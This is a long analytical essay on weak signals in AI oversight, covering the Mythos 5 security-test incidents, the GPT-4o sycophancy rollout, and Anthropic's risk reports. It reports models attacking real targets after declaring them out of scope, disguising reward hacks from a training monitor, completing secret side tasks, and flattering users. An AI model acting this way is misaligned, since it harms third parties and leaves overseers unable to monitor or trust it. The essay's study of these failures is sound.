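Järviniemi and colleagues found the same gap in their own replays. They edited a summary of the model's earlier work, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With enough edits, Mythos 5 mostly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

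Resampling can be wrong because another model invents the tool results, which can make a replay look artificial, and because a replay that starts in the middle keeps whatever the model had already done. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this analysis because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. But these problems have little to do with whether a model describes its own motives correctly, so resampling may add more to existing self-reports than another self-report would, even if it deserves less trust on its own.

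### "Weakly suggestive" interpretability

Anthropic used two interpretability tools, and both gave some sign that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. One tool measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Activations linked to words such as "perhaps" appeared at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment a simulation, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control. The other tool writes a short plain-language description of what an activation seems to represent. For 44 of 234 actions where the reasoning called the environment simulated, these descriptions indicated that it was real.

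Anthropic called these results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. That seems about right. The 44 cases have no control group to show how often the tool would label a simulated environment as real, and the tool's output is known to include fabrications. The cases also come from a single transcript, so they aren't 44 independent pieces of evidence.

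The tools also found signs that the models were making excuses, but these may only repeat what the visible text says. The internal research model said it would not attack a real target and then carried on in 210 cases, and the signal appeared in 10 of them. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model stopped, but it doesn't say how many of those there were. Of the 225 answers in which the model said it would not proceed, only 15 were followed by no further work on the task. If those 15 were the comparison group, there would be about a 50% chance of finding no signal in them even if the signal were equally common in both groups.

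Anthropic points out a more basic difficulty. A model that argues for continuing is writing a justification, so a tool that describes its activations as "building a justification for continuing" may be accurately summarizing the text, which adds nothing to reading it. An interpretability tool should get a separate vote only if it detects something that a reader of the transcript couldn't, and the unspoken doubts are better candidates for that than the excuses. Anthropic in effect gave the results a small vote by using them to support conclusions it had reached by other means.

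### The outside investigation

Anthropic's staff sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant, and the company has an interest in the answer. It signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The AI Security Institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR for a separate review.

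METR had published no findings from either investigation by early December 2026. In October it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August. For now, outsiders can check Anthropic's account only against the Mythos 5 transcript, which the company has released for analysis. Anyone can run a different monitor on it, with or without the reasoning. To tell whether 50 percent is a high flag rate, they would also need transcripts of ordinary exercises in which nothing went wrong.

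## Release decisions: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude in 2026

Anthropic's investigators could work backwards because they knew something had gone wrong, but people deciding on a release must weigh warnings before they know the outcome. OpenAI faced such a decision in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

OpenAI has published two accounts of what happened. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term user feedback and doesn't mention any doubts before the launch. The fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), does mention such doubts.

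The GPT-4o update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, the results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions, had generally looked good. The results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and OpenAI looked at their ratings and usage, had also looked good. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

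OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who tried it had liked it, a decision the company now says was wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a more specific warning. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag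 sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The difference matters because a company that is warned about a specific fault knows which test to run.

### Users liked the fault

The A/B test could not rule out sycophancy, because a model that has learned to flatter people will tend to do well on a test of whether people like it. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It then judged the result partly by the same kind of rating.

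Suppose that half of all sound updates win their A/B test, and 80 percent of sycophantic ones do. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in favour of sycophancy. If testers feel uneasy about 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 20 percent of sound ones, their unease has a ratio of 3. Together, the two results raise the chance of sycophancy from 5 percent to 20 percent, provided they are independent. OpenAI treated the users' approval as outweighing the testers' doubts, but that approval should have increased its suspicion that the update was sycophantic.

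The offline evaluations OpenAI used for launch decisions didn't detect the problem either, because none of them measured sycophancy. The testers' unease was a weak signal, but it was almost the only one the company had about this fault.

OpenAI could have delayed the launch to test for sycophancy, though it describes its choice as whether to withhold the update. Anthropic had built such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and OpenAI was already working on its own. ChatGPT already had a working model, so a short delay would have done fairly little harm. Vague unease justified running the test, even if it didn't justify abandoning the update.

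### OpenAI's promise

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to acting on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good", which comes close to giving testers a veto. It said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch.

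OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports less sycophancy in the main GPT-5 model than in GPT-4o, with offline scores of 0.052 and 0.145 respectively. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which weakens this evidence if the evaluation resembles that reward.

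In October 2025, OpenAI added an evaluation of emotional reliance. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it also tested the model on conversations that resembled real traffic, a broader check than a fixed list of difficult prompts.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise about qualitative warnings. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card contains only measurements. A company also writes release documents only for the models it releases, so these documents wouldn't show a launch that testers had stopped. They could still record testers' doubts and how the company resolved them.

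Staff judgement does appear elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, where it counts in favour of release. The main GPT-5 model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on a test of sexually exploitative content, but OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations low in severity. They may well have been right, but the promise was to listen to staff when their impressions are unwelcome.

The commercial pressure has also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 OpenAI set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. The April update had done well on measures that included whether users came back daily.

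### Two versions of Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic later faced a choice with weak signals on both sides. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, the model that went on to attack real systems during a security test. The first version's training included exercises meant to teach it appropriate boundaries. In one type, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get round the obstacle. The second version's training left out these exercises and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

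The second version did slightly worse on alignment evaluations. Anthropic noted that the difference was within the variation it had seen between runs, and that the scores were comparable to an earlier model's, Claude Mythos Preview. Staff found the second version much more usable. There was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy, and very little evidence that they helped. Anthropic released the second version.

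In September 2026, the company wrote that it was reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises had been a mistake. It no longer thinks the exercises did much to make the model lazy, and it thinks removing them probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment.

A weak signal did influence this decision, and it favoured the riskier version. Considering weak signals doesn't necessarily make an overseer more cautious, because some of them will be evidence that a safety measure is useless or annoying. Anthropic also seems to have held the two signals to different standards. It compared the alignment regression with normal variation, but describes no such comparison for the evidence of laziness.

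The staff's preference is also hard to interpret because the two versions differed in more than one way. A model that asks fewer questions may feel more usable whether or not it has done the boundary exercises.

### A shift of one standard deviation

A significance test calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if this probability is less than 5 percent. A likelihood ratio also accounts for how probable the difference would be if the model really were worse.

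Anthropic doesn't give the size of the regression. Suppose it was one standard deviation of the usual variation. Chance alone would produce a difference that large, in one direction or the other, 32 percent of the time, so it is nowhere near significant. Now compare the hypothesis of no real change with that of a real worsening of d standard deviations. If the variation follows a bell curve, an observed shift of z standard deviations has a likelihood ratio of

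exp(dz − d²/2).

When z and d are both 1, the ratio is about 1.65, or 2.2 decibans. That is weak evidence that the model is worse, but an overseer who reads "not significant" as "no difference" gives it no weight.

The ratio depends on how large a worsening the overseer has in mind. For a real worsening of two standard deviations, the same observation has a ratio of exactly 1. For three, the ratio is 0.22, so a small observed regression is evidence against a very large real one. A significant result isn't necessarily strong evidence, because one that only just passes the test, at 1.96 standard deviations, has a ratio of at most 6.8.

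With a single comparison, the test would miss a real worsening of one standard deviation 83 percent of the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about eight comparisons. If the variation comes from the evaluation itself, the company can run the evaluation eight times on each version.

The variation may instead come from training, since two models trained in the same way can turn out differently. The company would then need to train many models to learn what the exercises do, but it doesn't need to know that to choose between two finished models. If the second version really is worse, it doesn't matter for that choice whether the cause was the missing exercises or chance in training. Variation between training runs is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a regression in the model a company is about to release. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of variation it meant.

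### How costs can make the regression decisive

Suppose there was a 5 percent chance, before the regression, that the second version was materially worse. A likelihood ratio of 1.65 raises that to 8 percent. If releasing a worse model and needlessly keeping the less usable one are equally harmful, the threshold for withholding the second version is 50 percent and the regression makes no difference. If releasing a worse model is 12.5 times as harmful, the threshold falls to 7.4 percent and the regression changes the decision. It does so for any ratio of harms between about 11.5 and 19.

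The laziness evidence affects the other harm, that of needlessly keeping the first version. Suppose the company had allowed for a 10 percent chance that the exercises make the model lazy, and that laziness would triple this harm. Weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises that chance to 25 percent and the average harm by a quarter. Releasing a worse model is then only 10 times as harmful as needlessly keeping the first version, so the threshold rises to 9.1 percent.

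| Signals admitted | Chance that the second version is worse | Threshold | Version released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.0% | 7.4% | Second |
| Regression only | 8.0% | 7.4% | First |
| Laziness only | 5.0% | 9.1% | Second |
| Both | 8.0% | 9.1% | Second |

With these invented numbers, admitting both signals leads to the same choice as admitting neither, but with a higher cost ratio, admitting both would have kept the first version. An overseer can't know in advance which choice admitting weak signals will favor, but can at least apply the same standard to signals on both sides.

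Both signals could also have triggered the same experiment, and Anthropic ran something close to it after the incident. It took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through training and continued training it with more alignment exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

The experiment doesn't quite show what would have happened with the first version, because the branch had a broader set of exercises. Anthropic had also designed the 12 test scenarios to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other released models, which could exaggerate the branch's advantage. But even an imperfect experiment like this would have been more useful before the release than a judgement about what counts as noise.

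### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its safety policy requires extra safeguards for a model that can. Anthropic had designed automated evaluations to rule out this ability, but the model did too well on most of them. On one set of research tasks, it scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6. On another task, with experimental tooling, it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours.

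In the model's system card, Anthropic concluded that most of these evaluations were no longer useful for ruling out the capability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tooling. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

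Several of those five had also given conflicting answers, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses that result and rates the risk of catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

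METR, an evaluation nonprofit, reviewed this part of the risk report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with the survey. The most serious is that the lowest answer covered every probability below 50 percent, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have given the same unanimous result as 16 who put it at 1 percent.

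The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier trials of programmers' productivity.

The summaries METR saw gave no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard in the follow-up. But Anthropic contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could correct mistakes only in those answers, even though some of the other 11 people might have misunderstood the question too. METR (2026) had a smaller objection, which was that one of the five never directly answered the question during the follow-up and Anthropic counted this as a no.

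### What the survey was worth

Suppose 70 percent of staff would say yes if a model had reached the threshold, and 20 percent would if it hadn't. If their errors were unrelated, five yeses out of 16 would be about 92 times as likely for a model that hadn't reached the threshold as for one that had. No yeses would be about 6.5 million times as likely.

But the staff work for the same company and answered the same leading questions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a blog post by thezvi, quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure. If the staff's errors were as strongly correlated as the *Time* managers' forecasts in the airline section, at 0.60, the 16 would count as only 1.6 independent people. Scaling down the weight of the evidence to match gives ratios of roughly 0.64 for five yeses and 0.21 for none. Either result would then be mildly reassuring,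 but too weak to be the main support for a claim that a risk is very low.

The evaluations whose limits the model had exceeded also provided some evidence. Suppose that 95 percent of models above the threshold would exceed the limit on such an evaluation, along with 30 percent of models below it. Staying under the limit would then be strong evidence that a model is below the threshold, with a likelihood ratio of 1/14. Exceeding it would be weak evidence that the model is above the threshold, with a ratio of about 3.2. An overseer who drops the evaluation once a model exceeds the limit, because it can no longer rule anything out, discards that weak evidence. Anthropic didn't ignore it altogether, since it called the case against the capability "more tenuous than for any previous model" in the system card.

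A weak signal usually becomes the main one because the stronger evidence is no longer reassuring. That should make an overseer more worried, and it makes the details of the weak signal more important. Anthropic hadn't set a threshold for the survey in advance. It expected a sufficiently capable model to get "many affirmative responses", which leaves open whether five out of 16 is many. Earlier surveys focused on heavy users, while this one deliberately included others. Heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, but people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

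Anthropic did take one sensible precaution by preparing the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if the model had reached the threshold. The required security measures were also already in place. Mistakes in the survey therefore mattered less than if Anthropic had used it to avoid those safeguards. When the main signal is weak, limiting the harm from a mistake is sometimes easier for an overseer than improving the signal.

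METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field of research, not on the survey. Much of that evidence appeared only after the release. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the risk report, partly because AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. It recommends that future surveys include more staff, use neutral wording and offer answers that distinguish between very low probabilities. It also suggests tracking other indicators, such as spending on AI research and the efficiency of algorithms.

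### Counting the warnings that came to nothing

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias makes the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o look perceptive. The five employees who at first thought Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher seem to have been wrong, and nobody is likely to cite them as an example. A list of famous warnings will therefore leave out mistaken ones like theirs.

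OpenAI's accounts describe testers' unease before one bad release. The value of such unease as a warning also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about good updates, which the accounts don't cover.

The testers may also have missed problems. After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI went back to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report whether the testers had objected to the March version.

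A useful record would contain every warning, recorded before the launch with its date, its exact wording and the tester's estimate of how likely a problem was. It would also show which testers had no concerns. Someone would have to define a bad outcome in advance and decide when to check for it. The record should include warnings that the company later explained away, such as the survey's original five answers, and warnings that a safety measure is harmful, such as the evidence of laziness.

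If a company always obeys warnings against launching a model, it never sees whether release would have caused the predicted harm, so it can't learn which warnings were false alarms. It can partly solve this by continuing to test the withheld model.

The record should include regressions that companies dismiss as noise. OpenAI attributed three regressions in the GPT-5 card to noise, and wrote in its GPT-5.5 document that the regressions in most categories aren't statistically significant. Several regressions together may be meaningful even if each could be noise on its own. If three categories each get worse by one standard deviation and their noise is unrelated, the combined likelihood ratio for a general worsening of that size, compared with no change, is 4.5. An improvement of the same size in a fourth category has a ratio of 0.22 and cancels all three, so counting only the regressions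 would be as misleading as ignoring them.

Testers would build a track record slowly if only releases counted. If they had warned about one bad update and stayed silent about five good ones, their record would be perfect, but the 95 percent interval for their false alarm rate would still run from 0 to 52 percent. A blind test would be faster. OpenAI's engineers produced many candidate versions of the April update, and a company could mix such candidates with versions it had deliberately made sycophantic, then have testers judge them all without knowing which was which. Within weeks, this would measure how often testers raised false alarms and how often they caught the planted faults.

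## Anthropic's risk reports: the record of earlier models as evidence

A developer can use the record of its earlier models as evidence even when its testers have no track record. If the last ten models were widely used and none turned out to have dangerous aims, the eleventh probably doesn't either. Anthropic has used this argument, alongside evidence about the new model itself, in each of its four reports on the risk that misaligned models contribute to a catastrophe.

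The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), assessed the models in use in summer 2025. The later reports are part of Anthropic's safety policy, and the most recent is 186 pages long.

| Report | Main models | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
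| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

### From earlier models to a new one

Anthropic's April report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), argues that earlier models were used so much, and were so bad at hiding things, that Anthropic would expect to have seen warning signs if any of them had a coherent harmful goal, meaning one it pursued consistently. Anthropic saw none. The report concludes that Anthropic's way of training models tends to produce ones without such goals, and that a new model trained in much the same way probably lacks them too.

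The rest of the evidence concerns the new model. Besides the alignment audit, Anthropic monitors training for signs that the model is learning to misbehave. It tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic reward hacks, or ways of earning a reward by cheating, and about 90 percent set off enough flags to count as a severe issue. It then let Mythos Preview try to disguise hacks that the monitor reliably caught. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40 percent of them below the severe level. Interpretability has a minor role, as Anthropic wrote only that a limited amount of such work on recent models was further reassurance.

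Anthropic described its evidence about training as several independent lines and ranked them. It put monitoring of the training data first, then a check that the training tasks don't reward seeking power, and experience with earlier models last. The ranking amounts to giving that experience a vote with a small weight, though Anthropic didn't specify a number.

### What ten clean models are worth

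Suppose ten earlier models showed no sign of misalignment. If every rate of misalignment from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), and somebody would have noticed every misaligned model, the expected rate after n clean models is

1 / (n + 2).

For ten models this is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. That is far too high a risk of catastrophe to call very low, and it would take 98 clean models to bring the figure down to 1 percent.

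Few people would start from a uniform prior, under which half of all models are expected to be misaligned. But an overseer who starts from a lower figure bases it mostly on something other than the record of earlier models. If the prior puts the expected rate at 1 percent and carries as much weight as 100 earlier cases, ten clean models lower that rate only to 0.91 percent. Ten models are too few to show that misalignment is rare, though their record can rule out the idea that it is common.

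The calculation also changes if some misaligned models would have gone unnoticed. Let d be the chance that somebody notices a misaligned model. If the true rate is θ, ten models all look clean with probability (1 − dθ)¹⁰, and the expected rate becomes

∫ θ(1 − dθ)¹⁰ dθ / ∫ (1 − dθ)¹⁰ dθ,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. If people would notice half of the misaligned models, the expected rate is about 16.6 percent, twice the earlier figure. If they would notice one in five, it is 33 percent. If they would notice none, it stays at 50 percent, since the record then contains no information.

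The value of d depends on the kind of misalignment. If each bad act independently has a 20 percent chance of coming to light, a model that misbehaves ten times has an 89 percent chance of exposing itself at least once, compared with 20 percent for a model that misbehaves once. A clean record is therefore fairly good evidence against misalignment that shows up everywhere, but poor evidence against misalignment that needs a rare opportunity. Anthropic also considered a model that wants to misbehave but keeps a spotless record for months because it decides it can't risk getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6, because it would have expected clumsier models to fail at the strategy first.

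### Would anybody have noticed?

One of the security incidents described earlier suggests that d can be low. An early version of Opus 4.6 entered a real organisation's systems in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. Anthropic's April report counted Opus 4.6 among the models without warning signs, although the company had already had the transcript of the incident for about three months. The argument still holds as worded, because the incident didn't reveal a coherent harmful goal, but it depends on Anthropic noticing what its models do.

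The blogger thezvi makes the same objection in *Anthropic Risk Report* about the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, which the company found only by going back through old transcripts.

Low monitoring coverage was part of the problem. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's monitors read only 0.2 percent of the traffic in which the incidents behind the August rating happened. If Anthropic samples individual actions, its monitor would have read about four of the nearly 1,900 actions in the Mythos 5 run. That monitor flagged about 1 percent of the run's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, so the chance that it would have flagged at least one of those four is about 4 percent.

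A record can also look clean because problems weren't being logged. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for the outside workers who give feedback on Anthropic's models switched off the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests, along with the logging of what those classifiers would have flagged. About 133 million exchanges passed without a recorded flag, but with logging off, that was not evidence that they were safe. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of concerning misuse. According to thezvi, Anthropic has since raised its February rating for that category of risk from "very low" to "low".

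### Why a capability jump weakens the record

Mythos Preview was further ahead of Opus 4.6 than any earlier model had been of its predecessor, so Anthropic wrote in April that it gave the argument from earlier models less weight than before. It still thought the argument gave some evidence, because the jump was smaller in the parts of development that matter most for alignment.

"Less weight" can have a number. Let q be the chance that the new model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, and suppose that otherwise the overseer knows nothing and falls back on the uniform prior's 50 percent. The expected rate is then

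q × 8.3% + (1 − q) × 50%.

This is 12.5 percent if q is 0.9 and 29 percent if q is 0.5. In the second case, 25 of the 29 points come from the possibility that the record doesn't apply. Counting the old models more carefully doesn't help with that part, so an overseer needs some other basis for estimating the risk of a new kind of model.

A jump in capability could also undermine the assumption that models can't hide what they are doing. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, earlier models succeeded about zero percent of the time, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8 percent of the time. That rate is still low, but Anthropic warned that the test may be harder than real concealment in one respect, because the instructions state the secret task explicitly and the model may reveal it.

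In about 8 percent of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a training error let the code that assigned rewards read the model's reasoning, which can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this made. The same error affected the training of the model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, so it slightly weakens the evidence from both models.

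Anthropic wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that it hadn't known how much risk the model posed when it first let staff use it. The most concerning behaviour came to light when staff used an early version for complex work, not in the evaluation suite. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised actions such as gaining extra access or destroying things to get round an obstacle. Staff reports are noisier than designed evaluations, but these came from situations the evaluations hadn't covered.

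### Two lines of evidence and one assumption

In the August report, Anthropic broke its case into numbered claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that developers rely on. The third is that severe misalignment of a pervasive kind, unknown to Anthropic, is very unlikely. Four sub-claims support it:

| Evidence | What Anthropic concludes about such misalignment |
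|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| The specific training of the new models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Two ratings of "unlikely" and two of "somewhat unlikely" support a combined rating of "very unlikely" only if the four lines of evidence can fail independently. According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert capabilities.

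Take just the record and the audit. Both assume that models can't hide misbehaviour well. Suppose each misses a misaligned model 10 percent of the time when the assumption holds and always when it fails, and that it fails 5 percent of the time. If the misses are otherwise unrelated, the chance that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0595,

or about 6 percent. An overseer who multiplied 10 percent by 10 percent would get 1 percent, six times too low. And if a misaligned model has passed both checks, the chance that it is one that can hide is 84 percent.

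On these numbers, testing whether models can hide would help more than improving the audit, and so would adding a crude but independent check. Halving the chance that the shared assumption fails would lower the joint miss rate from 6 to 3.5 percent, while halving the audit's own misses, from 10 to 5 percent, would lower it only to 5.5. A third check that is as good as the other two but relies on the same assumption would lower it only to 5.1. A crude check that misses half of all misaligned models, whether or not they can hide, would lower it to 3.

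The record is probably better evidence than the example implies. The audit works only if the new model is bad at hiding misalignment, but the record can be reliable as long as the earlier, less capable models were bad at it. If Mythos Preview could fool an audit but Opus 4.6 couldn't, the clean history of Opus 4.6 would still be genuine. If the record fails outright in only half of the cases where the audit does, and otherwise misses 10 percent of misaligned models as usual, 3.7 percent of misaligned models would get past both.

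That is the best case for giving the record a vote of its own. But a model usually gets better at hiding because it has become more capable in general, which also makes it less like its predecessors, so the record tends to be weakest when the audit most needs support.

An appendix to Anthropic's February report also used Opus 4.6's continuity with past models as a basis for trusting its automated evaluation and monitoring tools. An overseer who trusts the audit partly because of the record, and then counts the record separately, counts some of the same evidence twice.

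### When a supportive argument lowers confidence

Safety engineers have studied this kind of case for years. To certify the software that shuts down a reactor, for example, they may combine one argument, or "leg", based on testing with another based on mathematical verification, hoping that one will hold if the other fails. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) built a probability model of a two-legged argument for an idealised safety system. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level.

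They also found that adding a second leg could sometimes leave less confidence than the first leg alone, even when the second turned out entirely favourable. They took no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

A good result can raise the chance that a model is misaligned when it is also a sign that the test doesn't work. Suppose 10 percent of models are misaligned and half of those can hide from any check. The other half pass a given check 10 percent of the time. Sound models have small faults too, so a check finds nothing in only 80 percent of them. If a first check finds nothing, the chance of misalignment falls from 10 to 7.1 percent. Most of the misaligned models that pass the first check can hide from any check, so 92 percent of them will also pass the second, compared with 80 percent of the sound ones. A second clean result therefore raises the chance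 of misalignment from 7.1 to 8.1 percent.

This example works only if many misaligned models can hide their misalignment. If only 5 percent can, as in the earlier calculation, a second spotless result still roughly halves the odds of misalignment. The lower figure seems closer to the truth for now, and Anthropic's assessments keep finding faults. An overseer should become more suspicious if an assessment of a very capable model ever finds none.

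Readers can react to an argument in the same way. thezvi had expected Anthropic to have stronger reasons than the ones it published in August, and after reading them became modestly less confident that the risk was low. That is reasonable if the published reasons are Anthropic's best, but it may have better ones in the parts of its reports that it withheld.

### From "very low" to "low"

On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the alignment risk rating in the summary of Mythos 5's system card from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document. Seven weeks later, the company raised its rating to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

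The main one was the British test in which Mythos 5 attacked real people and organisations. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic hadn't yet seen the transcripts when it changed the rating. It didn't publish its own analysis of them until October. Anthropic said the arguments in the August report probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain.

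So the incidents changed the rating without changing any step of the argument. This can be right, because an incident can cast doubt on the argument's assumptions while leaving every step as convincing as before if the assumptions hold. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent if the assumptions are sound and 5 percent if they aren't, and the overseer sees a 2 percent chance that they aren't. The overall risk is then about 0.20 percent. If an incident occurs that is three times as likely when the assumptions are unsound, the chance that they are unsound rises to 5.8 percent and the overall risk to 0.38 percent, nearly double.

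This is close to giving a weak signal a vote, except that nobody had set its weight in advance. It is hard to say whether one level was the right increase, because Anthropic attaches no probabilities to "very low" and "low". An outsider can't tell whether the risk rose by a fifth or tenfold.

thezvi thinks the change was too small and leans towards "medium". One of the objections is simple arithmetic. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose as "low". That is one part of the total, and the total can't be lower than one of its parts, so "very low" was never available.

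### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed parts of these reports since the pilot, each time agreeing with the broad conclusion but disputing some of the reasons for it.

METR's (2025) main disagreement with the pilot was about hidden reasoning. It thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious, which slightly lowered its confidence. It still considered such reasoning unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities and partly because of experience with previous models. So the outside reviewer found a gap in the developer's case, but relied partly on the same record as the developer to address it. That may well have been correct, but if the record was misleading, it misled both of them. METR also recommended that Anthropic track incidents, which would make the record more reliable.

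Anthropic's February conclusion about automated research rested mainly on the survey of 16 staff, as METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). In August, Anthropic wrote that it was less confident than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

METR returned to the subject in November with much better access, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But the two organisations disagreed about whether the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automated research. METR thought it plausible that they had. The disagreement matters because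 an early warning is meant to start preparations before the danger arrives.

The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues was less extensive, since it was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. Reviewers working only from a developer's report can find a bad inference but not an incident the developer missed, so their agreement adds little to the evidence that the record is clean.

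### Is the record an "outside view"?

The argument from earlier models resembles what *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) calls the outside view, which sets aside the details of a case and asks how similar cases turned out. The inside view works from those details and the plans for the case. Kahneman was once on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, a member who was an expert on curricula recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight more years to finish.

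The expert had known these figures and still given an optimistic estimate. Kahneman and Lovallo conclude that the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic forecast, because people who think about the details of a plan rarely imagine all the ways it can go wrong.

The outside view corrected optimism in that story, but in the risk reports it is the source of the optimism, and the worrying evidence comes from details of the new model, such as its better score at keeping secrets. An overseer who has learned to trust the outside view as a check on wishful thinking should notice when it no longer works that way.

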